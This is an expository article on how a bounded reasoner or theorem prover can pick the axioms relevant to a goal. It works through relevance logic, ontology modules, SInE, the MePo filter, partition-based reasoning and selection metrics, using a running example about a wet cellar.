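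Relevance is easier to decide when the parts of a knowledge base are loosely connected. If we draw a line from each cellar axiom to each symbol in it, the drawing has no loops. Treewidth measures how far a drawing is from having no loops, and *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* gives an algorithm for relevance whose running time is proportional to the number of clauses if the treewidth is fixed. However, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the treewidth, and under a standard assumption no algorithm avoids this. The paper illustrates this growth with 2 to the power 2⁵, which is about four billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶, which is about 18 billion billion.

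### Shared vocabulary

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation, so one might instead define relevance by what sentences are about. Relevance logics, which Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap did much to develop, reject the rule that a contradiction implies everything. They are best known for the variable-sharing condition, which says that "if A then B" is a theorem only if A and B share at least one sentence letter. In such a logic, {A4, A5, A10} no longer yields Umbrella, so the burst pipe is no longer relevant to the umbrella.

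Sedlár and Vigiani (2022), in *Relevant Reasoners in a Classical World*, use relevance logic for a reasoner's beliefs and standard logic for the facts themselves. Their reasoner can believe p and "not p" without believing everything else. If she believes p and believes q, she automatically believes "p and q", but she doesn't automatically believe q when she believes p and "if p then q". This fairly describes someone who hasn't yet connected A4 with A5.

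The variable-sharing condition is too weak to select axioms, though, because it requires some connection between the premises and the conclusion but doesn't require each premise to contribute. For example, "If Rain and Umbrella, then Rain" satisfies the condition and is a theorem of the usual relevance logics, although the premise Umbrella contributes nothing to the conclusion.

We could instead apply the idea to axioms one by one. If an axiom has to share a symbol with the goal, only A2 and A4 are relevant to WetCellar. Neither yields it without further facts, so this test leaves out necessary axioms. If a chain of shared symbols is enough, A1 to A7 are all relevant, even the slow walk, because A6 shares Rain with A1 and A7 shares Umbrella with A6.

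*Paraconsistency, resolution and relevance* (2019) explains why a chain of shared symbols may not establish relevance. It treats such a chain as a sign of potential relevance only, and reserves "relevant" for "or" statements that follow from the knowledge base when no shorter part of them does. Relevance in this sense does not pass along a chain. Suppose that Ann and Ben never go to the same party, and neither do Ben and Carla. If Ann is at a party, we can infer that Ben is not, and if Ben is there, we can infer that Carla is not. But we can infer nothing about Carla from whether Ann is there.

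In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed a different way to use vocabulary. He showed that any set of beliefs has a unique finest division into parts with no symbols in common, and he suggested that new information about one part should not change the others. The owner's six conditional axioms divide into two parts, one about the weather, the pipe and the cellar, and one about Tuesday and the market, which seems right. But if we add the facts A3, A5 and A8, the division becomes useless for her purposes. The nine axioms are equivalent to eight facts, one for each symbol, so they divide into eight parts. WetCellar is in a part of its own, and the burst pipe counts as irrelevant to it. This happens because Parikh's method divides everything that follows from the axioms, which already includes the answer the owner is looking for.

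Aravanis (2023) objects instead that Parikh's criterion does not constrain beliefs that do not divide into separate parts. If the owner had only the rules about the weather, the pipe and the cellar, the criterion would allow news about the umbrella to overturn any of them. Aravanis proposes a more general criterion that applies to individual sentences.

### Changes in probability

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), considered the idea that a fact is relevant to a hypothesis if learning it changes the hypothesis's probability. This covers evidence that falls short of proof, but it has trouble with evidence that cancels out. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the cellar is wet. She learns that the pipe has burst, which raises the chance to 90%, and that someone had already closed the main valve, which brings it back to 30%. Together the two facts leave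 the probability unchanged, but they are clearly relevant. Keynes therefore proposed that evidence is irrelevant only if nothing that follows from it, and did not already follow from what we knew, would change the probability.

Rudolf Carnap pointed out in 1950 that this makes almost everything relevant. Suppose the owner thinks that a wet cellar and a market are independent and each have a probability of 1/2. If she learns that there is a market, she can infer "there is a market or the cellar is wet". That weaker sentence has a probability of 3/4, and learning it alone would raise the probability of a wet cellar from 1/2 to 2/3. So the market counts as relevant to the cellar, and the same argument works for nearly any fact and any hypothesis.

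Peter Gärdenfors (1978) asked which general laws a notion of relevance should obey. One candidate is that two facts that are irrelevant separately should also be irrelevant together. The simple probabilistic definition violates this law. Suppose a cellar floods exactly when one of two valves is open and the other closed, and each valve is independently equally likely to be open or closed. Knowing the position of one valve doesn't change the probability of a flood, but knowing both positions settles whether the cellar floods. Under the law, we would have to count the valves as relevant, which seems right.

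But we can't use it to decide which of two facts is relevant when they only matter together. "The coin landed heads" and "the coin landed heads exactly if the cellar is wet" can each leave the probability of a wet cellar unchanged, though together they imply that the cellar is wet. Presumably the second is the relevant one because it mentions the cellar, but then we are judging relevance by shared vocabulary again.

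A more basic difficulty for a reasoner who selects axioms is that ordinary probability assigns 1 to whatever follows from what is certain. If the owner is certain of all nine axioms, WetCellar already has probability 1, and no axiom can raise it. The same is true of mathematical theorems. The definition could still work with Gaifman's local sets of sentences, since adding A4 to the set can change the probability of WetCellar, but someone then has to choose the set.

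### Effects, effort and agendas

The lemma Rain→WetCellar is useful because it saves effort, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson made effort part of their definition of relevance. Their book *Relevance* (1986) is mainly about how listeners understand what speakers mean. In their theory, information is relevant to a person if it has effects when she combines it with what she already has in mind. It might let her draw a conclusion she couldn't draw from either alone, strengthen a weak belief, or make her give one up. Its relevance increases with the size of these effects and decreases with the effort needed to process it.

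With A4 in mind, the owner can conclude at once from the message about the pipe that the cellar is wet. With A3 in mind, she can use the lemma to reach the same conclusion as from A1 and A2 with less effort, so the lemma is more relevant than they are. The definition in terms of minimal sufficient sets could not give this correct result. However, she can also conclude from A8 and A9 that there is a market, which is just as much of an effect. The theory measures relevance to a person, not to a question, so to apply it to premise selection, we have to count only effects that bring her closer to the goal.

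Critics object that Sperber and Wilson provide no way to measure effect or effort, or to weigh one against the other. Sperber and Wilson reply that people need only rough comparisons, and that the mind can monitor its own effort and progress without calculating either, much as we can tell that one task is more tiring than another. This is plausible for people, but it does not give a program's designer a method to implement.

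Timing is also a problem, because a fact's effects appear only once someone has processed it. Sperber and Wilson answer that a listener tries the most accessible interpretations first and stops at one that is as relevant as she expected. She looks for a context that makes the speaker's words relevant, rather than starting with a fixed context and asking what is relevant in it. This works well in conversation because the speaker has usually made the right context easy to find, but it may not be easy to find in the owner's memory.

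In *The Practical Logic of Cognitive Systems* (2003), Dov Gabbay and John Woods start from the idea that information is relevant when it helps to get things done. People have far less time and information than an institution such as NASA, yet they are rather good at staying on the point, and Gabbay and Woods think a theory of relevance should explain how this helps them use both sparingly. They count information as relevant to someone's agenda if processing it affects her in a way that advances or completes that agenda. The agenda supplies the question that is missing from Sperber and Wilson's theory. A5 advances the owner's inquiry into her cellar, while A6 would advance a different agenda, such as getting to the market dry.

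The word "advances" is too broad. If the thought that it is Tuesday reminds the owner of her plumber, who comes on Tuesdays, then A8 has advanced her inquiry and is relevant to it. We might accept this, since the thought did help her, but then relevance depends on accidents of one person's memory, and nobody could have predicted it from the axioms. A false message that made her stop looking would also complete her agenda, so the account must also require that she complete it correctly.

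Gabbay and Woods argue that people generalise hastily from small samples and get things roughly right, and that they can mostly tolerate the resulting mistakes and learn from them. By the same reasoning, a quick and fallible sense of relevance may be good enough, provided that wrong selections waste only a little of the reasoner's time.

### Modules of an ontology

Engineers who maintain large ontologies define relevance more exactly. Someone who needs only the heart terms from a medical ontology wants a small part of it that supports all the same conclusions about hearts. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) defines this part, called a module, as a subset of the axioms that preserves all relevant consequences in a chosen vocabulary. In the owner's knowledge base, {A4, A5} is a module for the vocabulary {WetCellar}, because it implies that the cellar is wet, which is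 the only non-trivial consequence of the nine axioms in that vocabulary. {A4, A5} is not a module for {Rain, WetCellar}, because it doesn't imply Rain, but {A3, A4, A5} is. A reasoner can extract a module once and use it to answer every question in its vocabulary.

This guarantee can take a very large amount of computation to check. Ontologies usually use description logics, which are mostly restricted forms of first-order logic designed to keep ordinary reasoning manageable. Checking that a set is a module means showing that the remaining axioms add no new consequences in the vocabulary. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles*, show that this kind of question is 2ExpTime-complete for a range of fairly simple description logics, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology. *Separating Data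 Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves that a further exponential is unavoidable in a language that can also name individuals.

A stricter definition of a module requires it to allow only interpretations of the vocabulary that are also possible under the whole ontology. According to *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning*, no algorithm can check this even for EL, a description logic in which ordinary reasoning is fast. A reasoner that can answer questions quickly may therefore still be unable to find out which axioms the answers depend on.

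Engineers avoid this problem with a test called locality, which *Syntactic vs. Semantic Locality* (2012) describes. In one version of the test, an axiom is local if it is true whatever the terms in the vocabulary mean, as long as every other term applies to nothing. In another version, every other term applies to everything. A local axiom places no constraint on the vocabulary, so we can leave it out. The procedure selects every axiom that is not local, adds the terms in those axioms to the vocabulary, and repeats until all the remaining axioms are local.

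For sentence letters, the corresponding move is to make every symbol outside the vocabulary true. Starting from {WetCellar}:

1. A2 and A4 become "if true, then WetCellar", which can be false, so they go in. The other seven axioms are true. The vocabulary now includes FullGutter and BurstPipe.
2. A1 becomes "if true, then FullGutter", and A5 is simply BurstPipe. Both can be false, so they go in, and Rain joins the vocabulary.
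3. A3 is Rain, so it goes in. A6 becomes "if Rain, then true", which cannot be false, so it stays out, as do A7, A8 and A9.

The owner has found A1 to A5, the same five axioms that belong to minimal sufficient sets, without deriving anything. If she makes the outside symbols false instead, she adds A3, A5 and A8 in the first round, because each is just the claim that an outside symbol is true. These bring in their neighbours, and she ends up with all nine axioms.

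The test also selects too much in other cases. Suppose the owner believes Earthquake→WetCellar but has no reason to think there has been an earthquake. This rule belongs to no minimal sufficient set, but the test turns it into "if true, then WetCellar" and puts it in the module. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* calls locality surprisingly effective in practice, but notes that all the practical methods for expressive languages can produce modules much larger than necessary. A faster version of the test inspects only the grammatical form of each axiom, so it needs no reasoning program. It can fail to detect that a complicated axiom is trivially true, and so keep an axiom it could have dropped.

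### Judging a selection and guiding one

Locality can guide a choice because the owner applies it to one axiom at a time, before she knows the answer. She can use most of the other accounts only to judge a choice afterwards. To know that A4 belongs to a minimal sufficient set, she needs a derivation that uses it, and by then she no longer needs to select. Exact modules and Parikh's division likewise depend on what the whole knowledge base implies. These accounts are still valuable as standards, since a designer who already has the proofs can use them to measure how well a selection method works. The definitions that appeal to probability, effects or agendas can guide a reasoner who has learned from earlier questions what tends to help, but they don't include a way to estimate this the first time.

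Plaisted and Yahya (2003), in *A relevance restriction strategy for automated deduction*, describe a test that can be applied before searching for a proof. They link two clauses if one contains a statement that the other denies, and count the links from each clause to the negated goal. In the cellar example, A2 and A4 are one link away, A1 and A5 two, A3 three, A6 four and A7 five, while A8 and A9 are not connected. If the smallest contradiction needs n clauses (or, in first-order logic, n instances of clauses), the prover can ignore every clause that is n or more links from the negated goal. Here n is three, for A4, A5 and the negated goal, so A1, A2, A4 and A5 are enough. The excluded clauses are certainly unnecessary for that proof, but some of the remaining ones may also be irrelevant.

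However, working out n exactly is as hard as testing whether the clauses are contradictory, so Plaisted and Yahya recommend starting with a small limit and raising it. A test that is practical to run in advance therefore tends to err in one of two ways. Locality never drops an axiom that the goal requires, but it may keep far too many. A small limit on distance, or a score that counts shared symbols, keeps few axioms but may drop one that the goal requires. Both kinds of test also examine sentences one at a time or by their links to others, whereas Jerry Fodor argued that what is relevant can depend on everything a person believes.

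## How can axioms be chosen by the symbols they contain?

A program can identify the symbols in an axiom without deriving anything from it. Most methods that theorem provers use to select axioms need little more information than that. They start from the goal and work outwards through shared symbols, and they differ mainly in how they choose which axioms to add and when they stop.

### Working outwards from the goal

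The oldest of these methods is the set of support strategy, which Larry Wos and his colleagues introduced in 1965. It restricts a prover's inferences rather than its axioms. A resolution prover using this strategy starts with only the negated goal in a set called the set of support. The prover may combine two clauses only if at least one is in the set, and it adds every clause it derives to the set. It therefore never combines two axioms with each other.

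In the cellar example, the set of support rules out all six pairs of axioms that resolution could combine. The prover can start only by joining "not WetCellar" to A2 or to A4. Joining it to A4 gives "not BurstPipe", which contradicts A5. Joining it to A2 gives "not FullGutter", which A1 turns into "not Rain", and this contradicts A3. The whole search takes five steps and never uses A6, A7, A8 or A9.

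MacCartney, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Practical Partition-Based Theorem Proving for Large Knowledge Bases*, tested the strategy on 730 Cyc axioms about spatial relationships. One query took 4,343 resolution steps when the prover could make any inference, and 467 with the set of support.

With plain resolution, the strategy never misses a proof if the axioms are consistent. If they contradict one another, it can miss proofs that depend only on the contradiction, but this is hardly a loss. Suppose the owner adds A10, "not WetCellar", and asks whether the moon is made of cheese. In standard logic, the contradiction implies that it is, but no axiom mentions the moon, so the negated goal has nothing to combine with and the search ends at once.

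Most modern provers also rank the parts of each clause and resolve only on the highest-ranked ones. Meng and Paulson (2007), in *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, point out that combining the set of support with such a ranking can miss proofs. But they found that the set of support greatly improved the success rate of SPASS, one of the provers they tested.

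Plaisted and Yahya's relevance distance counts the links between a clause and the negated goal, so that a prover can remove distant clauses before the search begins. They argue that this suits some long proofs better than the set of support, which also brings in clauses far from the goal when the prover searches deeply. With a limit on distance, the prover can build a long derivation from a few nearby clauses.

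They combine the limit with a second test, which removes any clause containing a statement or negated statement whose opposite appears in no remaining clause. Such a clause is useless because the prover must cancel every part of a clause to reach a contradiction. In the cellar example, no clause contains the negation of SlowWalk, so the test removes A7. No remaining clause then contains the negation of Umbrella, so it removes A6 as well, and then A9 and A8 in the same way. This leaves A1 to A5.

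The two tests work better together. The limit that fits the smallest proof keeps A1, A2, A4 and A5 but excludes A3. No remaining axiom asserts Rain, so the second test removes A1. Then none asserts FullGutter, so it removes A2. The two axioms left, A4 and A5, are the smaller of the two minimal sufficient sets. However, the owner can't know the right limit in advance.

A search can also start from several places at once. In one of Plaisted and Yahya's examples, a traveller has a large collection of facts about direct connections between cities and wants to know whether she can get from one city to another. Any proof must use both the fact about where she is and the negated goal about where she wants to be, so she can measure distance from each separately and ignore every city that is too far from either. Measuring only from the nearer of the two would make her keep cities that are close to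 her starting point but in the wrong direction.

Meng and Paulson tried the distance method on their own problems. It was easy to program, but it selected too many clauses after two or three rounds and could not handle equations.

### Following shared symbols

A simpler method selects every axiom that a chain of shared symbols connects to the goal, regardless of whether one clause denies what another asserts. In the cellar example, it again selects A1 to A7.

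According to Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, this closure preserves completeness as long as the problem doesn't involve equality. Equality can break completeness because it can connect sentences that share no names. For example, "everything is identical to Rex" implies that Cicero is identical to Tully, but the two sentences share only the word "identical", which these methods don't count as a symbol.

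In practice, the closure is far too large. Hoder and Voronkov, in *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning*, found that it usually contained all or nearly all the axioms in the collections they tested. A few very common symbols cause this. Many ontologies consist almost entirely of statements that one thing is an instance or a subclass of another, so once "subclass" counts as relevant, nearly all the axioms do too. Stopping after a few rounds doesn't help much, because a common symbol can be in the goal itself or appear in the first round.

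If the program never followed common symbols, it could not reach the axiom that a subclass of a subclass is a subclass. Many proofs need this axiom, and its only symbol, "subclass", is a common one. Hoder and Voronkov suggest that a common symbol should lead only to axioms in which every symbol is common.

### Giving each axiom a score

Meng and Paulson wanted to connect automatic provers to Isabelle, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks each step. A user would press a button, and Isabelle would send the current goal to the provers along with theorems from its library. Meng and Paulson collected 285 such problems, 124 of which came from proofs about security protocols. At first the provers seldom solved more than 60% of them in 50 seconds, although 52 needed only two or three clauses.

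Meng and Paulson found that giving a prover fifty extra clauses at the start harmed its performance. They had assumed the extra clauses would make no difference, because a prover generates hundreds of thousands of clauses as it works.

Their filter keeps a pool of relevant symbols, which at first contains only the symbols in the goal. It then works in rounds:

1. For each clause it has not yet selected, the filter counts the clause's symbols, n, and how many of them are in the pool, m. The clause's score is m/n.
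2. It selects every clause whose score reaches the pass mark p, and adds the symbols in those clauses to the pool.
3. It raises the pass mark to p′ = p + (1 − p)/c and starts again. It stops when a round selects nothing.

The number c controls how quickly the test gets stricter. If c is 2, each round halves the gap between the pass mark and 1. A clause can therefore pass in a late round only if nearly all its symbols are already in the pool.

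Suppose the owner applies this filter with p = 0.5 and c = 3.2. In the first round the pool contains only WetCellar. A2 and A4 each have one of their two symbols in the pool, so they score 1/2 and just pass. (In the paper's prose a score must exceed the pass mark, but in its pseudo-code an equal score is enough.) FullGutter and BurstPipe join the pool, and the pass mark rises to about 0.66. A5 now passes with a score of 1, but A1 fails with 1/2 because Rain is not in the pool. The third round selects nothing, so the filter returns A2, A4 and A5. This set is sufficient, although A2 is useless without A1 and A3.

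The result depends heavily on the settings and on what else the owner knows. With p = 0.6, no axiom passes the first round and the filter selects nothing. If she keeps p at 0.5 but has never heard about the pipe, so A4 and A5 are missing, the filter selects A2 and then stops. She can't derive WetCellar from A2 alone, although A1 and A3 were available and would have completed the proof.

Meng and Paulson refined the score by giving more weight to rare symbols, because sharing a rare symbol is better evidence of relevance than sharing a common one. A relevant symbol that occurs n times in the problem counts as 1 + 2/log(n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, a symbol that occurs once has a weight of about 3.9, and one that occurs a thousand times about 1.3. If M is the total weight of the clause's relevant symbols and k is the number of its other symbols, the score is M/(M + k).

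The irrelevant symbols keep a weight of 1 however rare they are. When Meng and Paulson weighted them by rarity too, the filter rejected many useful clauses containing Skolem functions, which are names that a prover invents for things that exist according to an axiom. These names are very rare, so they counted heavily against those clauses.

The weighting raises A1's score in the second round from 0.5 to 0.74, because FullGutter occurs only twice in the owner's axioms. With p = 0.5 and c = 3.2, A1 passes and adds Rain to the pool, and A3 passes in the third round. A6 scores 0.71 in that round, because Rain is slightly more common than FullGutter, and misses the pass mark, which has risen to 0.76. The filter therefore selects exactly A1 to A5. If A4 and A5 are missing, it selects A1, A2 and A3, so she can still prove that the cellar is wet.

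### What the filter gained and lost

After extensive tests, Meng and Paulson got their best results with p = 0.6 and c = 2.4. In an example with the prover Vampire, success peaked sharply at a pass mark of 0.6, which cut the average problem from 909 clauses to 142. Above that, the filter began to remove too many clauses that the proofs needed.

Even at the best setting, 8% of the filtered problems lacked an essential clause, although some of these might have had other proofs. Meng and Paulson could check for missing clauses without running a prover because they had recorded which clauses occurred in known proofs. The three provers they tested still solved more problems with the filter than without it under nearly all conditions, with time limits between 10 and 300 seconds. Either the smaller search more than made up for the missing clauses, or the provers would not have solved those 8% of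 problems anyway.

The advantage of filtering depends on a short time limit. In two of the six prover configurations, results for unfiltered problems were already overtaking those for filtered problems as the limit grew.

Meng and Paulson next gave the filter every theorem available in Isabelle, about twenty times as much input as before. Some combinations of symbols appeared in very many library theorems. The filter would select all these theorems at once, add their symbols to the pool, and select even more in the next round. They prevented this by capping the number of clauses the filter could add per round. The best cap was 40 for SPASS, 60 for Vampire and 100 for the prover E. The cap kept the selection small, so they could relax the other settings to p = 0.5 and c = 3.2 to reduce the risk of losing an essential clause. Even with 300 seconds per problem, Vampire's success rate was nine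 percentage points higher with the filter.

They also tried using the library's division of theorems into theories. They gave all the theorems in a theory a shared dummy symbol, so that selecting one would slightly favour the others. This helped SPASS but harmed E and Vampire, which suggests that theorems filed together are not reliably useful together.

The filter kept rejecting the rule that A is a subset of B if every member of A is a member of B, so Meng and Paulson made this one theorem an exception and included it every time. A person doing set theory would use the rule without thinking, but a filter that uses only symbols can't identify which rules are useful in general.

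### Letting the rarest symbol decide

Kryštof Hoder's SInE (SUMO Inference Engine, named after a large ontology of general concepts) relies on rarity more directly. Large knowledge bases often define specialised terms using more general ones, which tend to occur in more axioms. The rarest symbol in an axiom is therefore a reasonable guess at what the axiom defines. SInE selects an axiom when that symbol is relevant to the problem, but not when only its more common symbols are.

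Let occ(s) be the number of axioms that contain the symbol s. A symbol s triggers an axiom A if s occurs in A and occ(s) ≤ occ(s′) for every symbol s′ in A, so symbols that tie for rarest all trigger the axiom. SInE starts with the goal's symbols, selects every axiom they trigger, adds the symbols in those axioms, and repeats until it finds no new axioms.

| Axiom | Its symbols, with the number of axioms that contain each | Symbols that trigger it |
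|---|---|---|
| A1 | Rain 3, FullGutter 2 | FullGutter |
| A2 | FullGutter 2, WetCellar 2 | FullGutter, WetCellar |
| A3 | Rain 3 | Rain |
| A4 | BurstPipe 2, WetCellar 2 | BurstPipe, WetCellar |
| A5 | BurstPipe 2 | BurstPipe |
| A6 | Rain 3, Umbrella 2 | Umbrella |
| A7 | Umbrella 2, SlowWalk 1 | SlowWalk |
| A8 | Tuesday 2 | Tuesday |
| A9 | Tuesday 2, Market 1 | Market |

WetCellar triggers A2 and A4. FullGutter then triggers A1, BurstPipe triggers A5, and Rain triggers A3. Rain does not trigger A6 because Umbrella is rarer. The selection therefore stops at A1 to A5. The locality test for ontology modules selected the same five axioms, but SInE, unlike locality, can omit an axiom that the goal requires.

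Suppose the owner learns two more facts about full gutters, FullGutter→Puddle and FullGutter→Noise. FullGutter now occurs in four axioms and Rain in only three, so FullGutter no longer triggers A1. SInE selects A2, A4 and A5, but no axioms about rain. She can still prove her goal from the burst pipe, but if she had no axioms about the pipe, SInE would select only A2 and she would fail. The new facts changed the selection only by changing the counts, since neither has anything to do with whether rain fills the gutter.

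Hoder and Voronkov give an example in which adding a fact stops SInE from selecting the axioms needed to prove a goal. The axioms state, among other things, that beer is a beverage, that beverages are liquids and that Guinness is a beer. The goal is to prove that beer is a liquid. SInE selects just the three axioms that the proof needs. If we add that pilsner is a beer, "beer" becomes more common than "beverage" and no longer triggers the axiom that beer is a beverage. SInE then selects only the axiom that the subclass relation is transitive.

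To make the method less fragile, SInE has a setting called tolerance, a number t of at least 1. With tolerance t, s triggers A if occ(s) ≤ t × occ(s′) for every symbol s′ in A. In the enlarged cellar example, FullGutter triggers A1 again once t is at least 4/3, since 4 is then no more than t × 3, and SInE selects A1 to A5 as before. At t = 1.5, Rain also triggers A6, and at t = 2, Umbrella triggers A7. At t = 4, the selection also includes the two new facts about gutters, which makes it the same as the closure under shared symbols.

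On a large knowledge base, a small change in tolerance can greatly change how many axioms SInE selects. Hoder and Voronkov tried SInE on a version of Cyc with more than 3.3 million axioms. With no limit on the number of rounds, it selected about 36,000 axioms for an average problem at a tolerance of 1, about 495,000 at 1.2, and about two million at 5. Limiting it to one round reduced the selection at tolerance 1 to 29 axioms.

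SInE is also fast. It counts the symbols and records which symbols trigger which axioms only once for the whole knowledge base. After that, the time it needs for a question depends on how many axioms it selects, not on the size of the knowledge base. This matters for a bounded reasoner because inspecting three million axioms for every question would use up much of the time that selection is meant to save.

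Hoder and Voronkov ran Vampire with and without SInE on problems from Cyc, SUMO and Mizar, a library of formal mathematics. They measured a problem's size by its number of atoms, or basic statements. Of the problems with at least 10,000 atoms, Vampire solved 721, including 243 only with SInE and 64 only without it. It solved 50 problems with at least 1.28 million atoms, and only with SInE, so the 64 it solved only without SInE were all smaller.

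No single setting worked for every problem. An unlimited number of rounds was always a good choice for the hard problems from Cyc and SUMO. For Mizar, it worked for only 147 of the 231 hard problems that Vampire could solve, and Vampire solved 39 of them with only one of the limits tested. Mizar goals usually contain many symbols, so even the first round selected thousands of axioms. Trying several settings therefore works better than relying on the best one.

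SInE also won the large-theory division of the annual competition for theorem provers in 2008, solving 88 of 150 problems, twelve more than the runner-up. In 2009, the four systems that used it took the first four places and solved between 35 and 69 of the 100 problems, while the best of the other three systems solved 18.

Schulz and colleagues used SInE to look for contradictions among axioms when there is no goal. They pick a symbol, treat the axioms that contain it as the goal, and let SInE select more axioms. A prover then checks whether the selected axioms contradict one another. In an edition of SUMO with 55,588 formulas, they found 653 contradictory selections. Every contradiction they extracted involved the same faulty axiom, a definition of the union of two classes that used "instance" where it should have used "member". In the cellar example, starting from WetCellar would select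 A4, A5 and A10, which together are contradictory.

### Dividing the axioms by vocabulary

Meng and Paulson's filter and SInE keep their selections small by accepting that they will sometimes discard an axiom that the goal needs. Eyal Amir and Sheila McIlraith developed an alternative, partition-based reasoning, which discards nothing but limits which axioms the prover can combine directly. MacCartney and colleagues describe how it works:

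1. The program draws a graph in which each symbol is a point, and joins two symbols if they occur in the same axiom.
2. It groups the symbols into overlapping clusters and arranges these in a tree, so that a symbol in two clusters is also in every cluster on the path between them. Each cluster receives the axioms that contain only its symbols.
3. The prover reasons separately within each cluster. It passes a conclusion to the next cluster on the way to the goal only if the conclusion uses no symbols except those that the two clusters share.

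In the cellar example, one cluster contains the symbols Rain and FullGutter, and therefore the axioms A1 and A3. The prover derives FullGutter there and passes it to the cluster for FullGutter and WetCellar, which holds A2 and the goal. In a third cluster it derives WetCellar from A4 and A5 and passes that on too. In the cluster for Rain and Umbrella, it derives Umbrella but does not pass it on, because that cluster shares only Rain with the next cluster towards the goal. The prover never derives SlowWalk. It still wastes a step deriving Market from A8 and A9, but does not pass Market to another cluster.

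This method never loses a proof, provided the prover can find every relevant consequence in the shared vocabulary. The guarantee comes from the interpolation theorem, which William Craig proved in 1957. If p implies q in first-order logic, there is a sentence r such that p implies r, r implies q, and r contains only symbols that p and q share. So the axioms in one cluster can make their whole contribution to a proof in the next through a sentence in the shared vocabulary. FullGutter is such a sentence, because it sums up everything that A1 and A3 contribute to answering a question about the cellar.

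The method is efficient only if neighbouring clusters share few symbols, so that the prover has few conclusions to pass between them. Common symbols are a problem here too, because a symbol like "subclass" that occurs in nearly every axiom also occurs in nearly every cluster, and the restriction on what the prover may pass on then excludes far fewer conclusions.

On the 730 Cyc axioms, passing conclusions between clusters took between a third and two-thirds fewer resolution steps than unrestricted search for most queries. The set of support often saved more. The main weakness of passing conclusions was that the prover still made every possible inference within each cluster. MacCartney and colleagues therefore added a rule that directs inference within a cluster towards conclusions in the shared vocabulary, which also preserves completeness. For the hardest query they report, the number of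 steps fell from 25,956 to 1,285, while the set of support alone needed 38,943.

The clusters also suggest an order for eliminating symbols, starting with those farthest from the goal. The researchers did even better when they combined this order with the set of support, and the same query took 594 steps. This combination gives up the guarantee of finding a proof when one exists, but it answered every query in their tests. Another combination without the guarantee was about as fast when it worked but failed on a few queries. These tests are encouraging, but they used only 730 axioms with 150 symbols, a small sample of Cyc, all on one topic.

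### Symbol-based selection in current provers

Suda (2020), in *Aiming for the Goal with SInE*, describes SInE as routine in provers that deal with large theories, and also uses it to estimate roughly how far each axiom is from the goal. Axioms that SInE reaches in later rounds count as more distant. Suda made Vampire postpone these axioms instead of deleting them, and Vampire solved more problems as a result. If SInE misjudges an axiom, the mistake then delays the proof but doesn't make it impossible. Sharma and colleagues' method for Cyc has the same advantage.

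Meng and Paulson's filter is also still in use, now under the name MePo. According to *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), the user's guide to the tool that grew out of their project, Isabelle by default combines MePo with a filter that learns from earlier proofs. The tool uses MePo alone when it runs automatically for a few seconds on each new theorem a user enters. It passes about 50 to 1,000 facts to the prover, depending on which prover is used.

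Other systems treat the selection method as a replaceable part. The release notes for version 4.26 of the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2025) describe automatic proof commands that call whichever selection method the user has set up. The developers also renamed premise selection "library suggestions" because they didn't expect users to know the research literature. In a later release, these suggestions are among the methods that Lean's general "try" command runs in parallel.

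According to Blanchette's guide, MePo works best when the goal contains some unusual symbols. If all of them are common, it can't discriminate among the hundreds of facts that share them. The University of Freiburg's lecture slides *Sledgehammer* give an example from a proof about security protocols. The goal is that anything already used before a protocol starts also counts as used after any series of events. MePo ranked two of the lemmas that the proof needs 6,807th and 6,808th, probably because they describe the initial state with several symbols that the goal doesn't contain. Another lemma in the proof is the rule about subsets that Meng and Paulson had to force their filter to include. MePo also keeps no record of which facts have been useful, so it would rank the first two lemmas just as low even if they had appeared in a hundred similar proofs.

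## What should a reasoner do when the chosen axioms give no answer?

If a prover receives MePo's top thousand facts for the security-protocol goal, it will lack two lemmas that the known proof needs. It will probably run until its time is up and report nothing, and the user must then decide what to try next. An attempt like this can fail for four reasons:

- The knowledge base contains a needed axiom that is missing from the selected set.
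- The selected set is sufficient, but it contains so many other axioms that the prover gets lost among their consequences.
- The selected set is sufficient and small enough, but the prover needed more time.
- The goal does not follow even from the whole knowledge base.

The remedies conflict, since the user should add axioms in the first case, remove some in the second, wait in the third and stop in the fourth. In *Evaluation of Axiom Selection Techniques*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that a timeout "provides no information" about whether the selection was adequate. A selection can also be too large and still lack an axiom the proof needs.

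A counterexample is more informative than a timeout. Suppose the owner of the cellar has selected only A2, and her prover finds a world where the gutter is empty and the cellar is dry. A2 is true in that world and WetCellar is false, so A2 alone cannot prove WetCellar, and neither more time nor fewer axioms can help. Either the selection is missing an axiom or the goal does not follow even from the full set. But in first-order logic no method always finds a proof or a counterexample, so some timeouts are unavoidable.

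### How often each cause occurs

Liu and colleagues wanted to evaluate selections without running a prover, so they compared each selection with the minimal sufficient sets they already knew for the goal. Three of their measures are useful here:

- Precision is 0 if the selection contains no known minimal sufficient set. Otherwise it is the size of such a set divided by the number of axioms selected. If the selection contains several, the largest fraction counts.
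- Selectivity is the fraction of the available axioms that the method selects.
- Adequacy is the fraction of problems for which the selection contains a known minimal sufficient set.

SInE's selection for the cellar, A1 to A5, has a precision of 3/5. Selecting all nine axioms gives 1/3, selecting {A4, A5} gives 1, and selecting only A2 gives 0.

Liu and colleagues used 2,078 theorems from the Mizar library, each in two versions. The small version has at most 67 axioms, chosen by a knowledgeable user. The large version has every axiom that precedes the theorem in the library, up to 4,563. On the 1,369 large problems with known proofs, Vampire's version of SInE selected 40% of the axioms on average. Its selections were adequate for 87% of the problems, but their average precision was only 0.03. A much cruder method, which selects every axiom that shares a predicate with the goal, had the same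 precision and was adequate for 81%.

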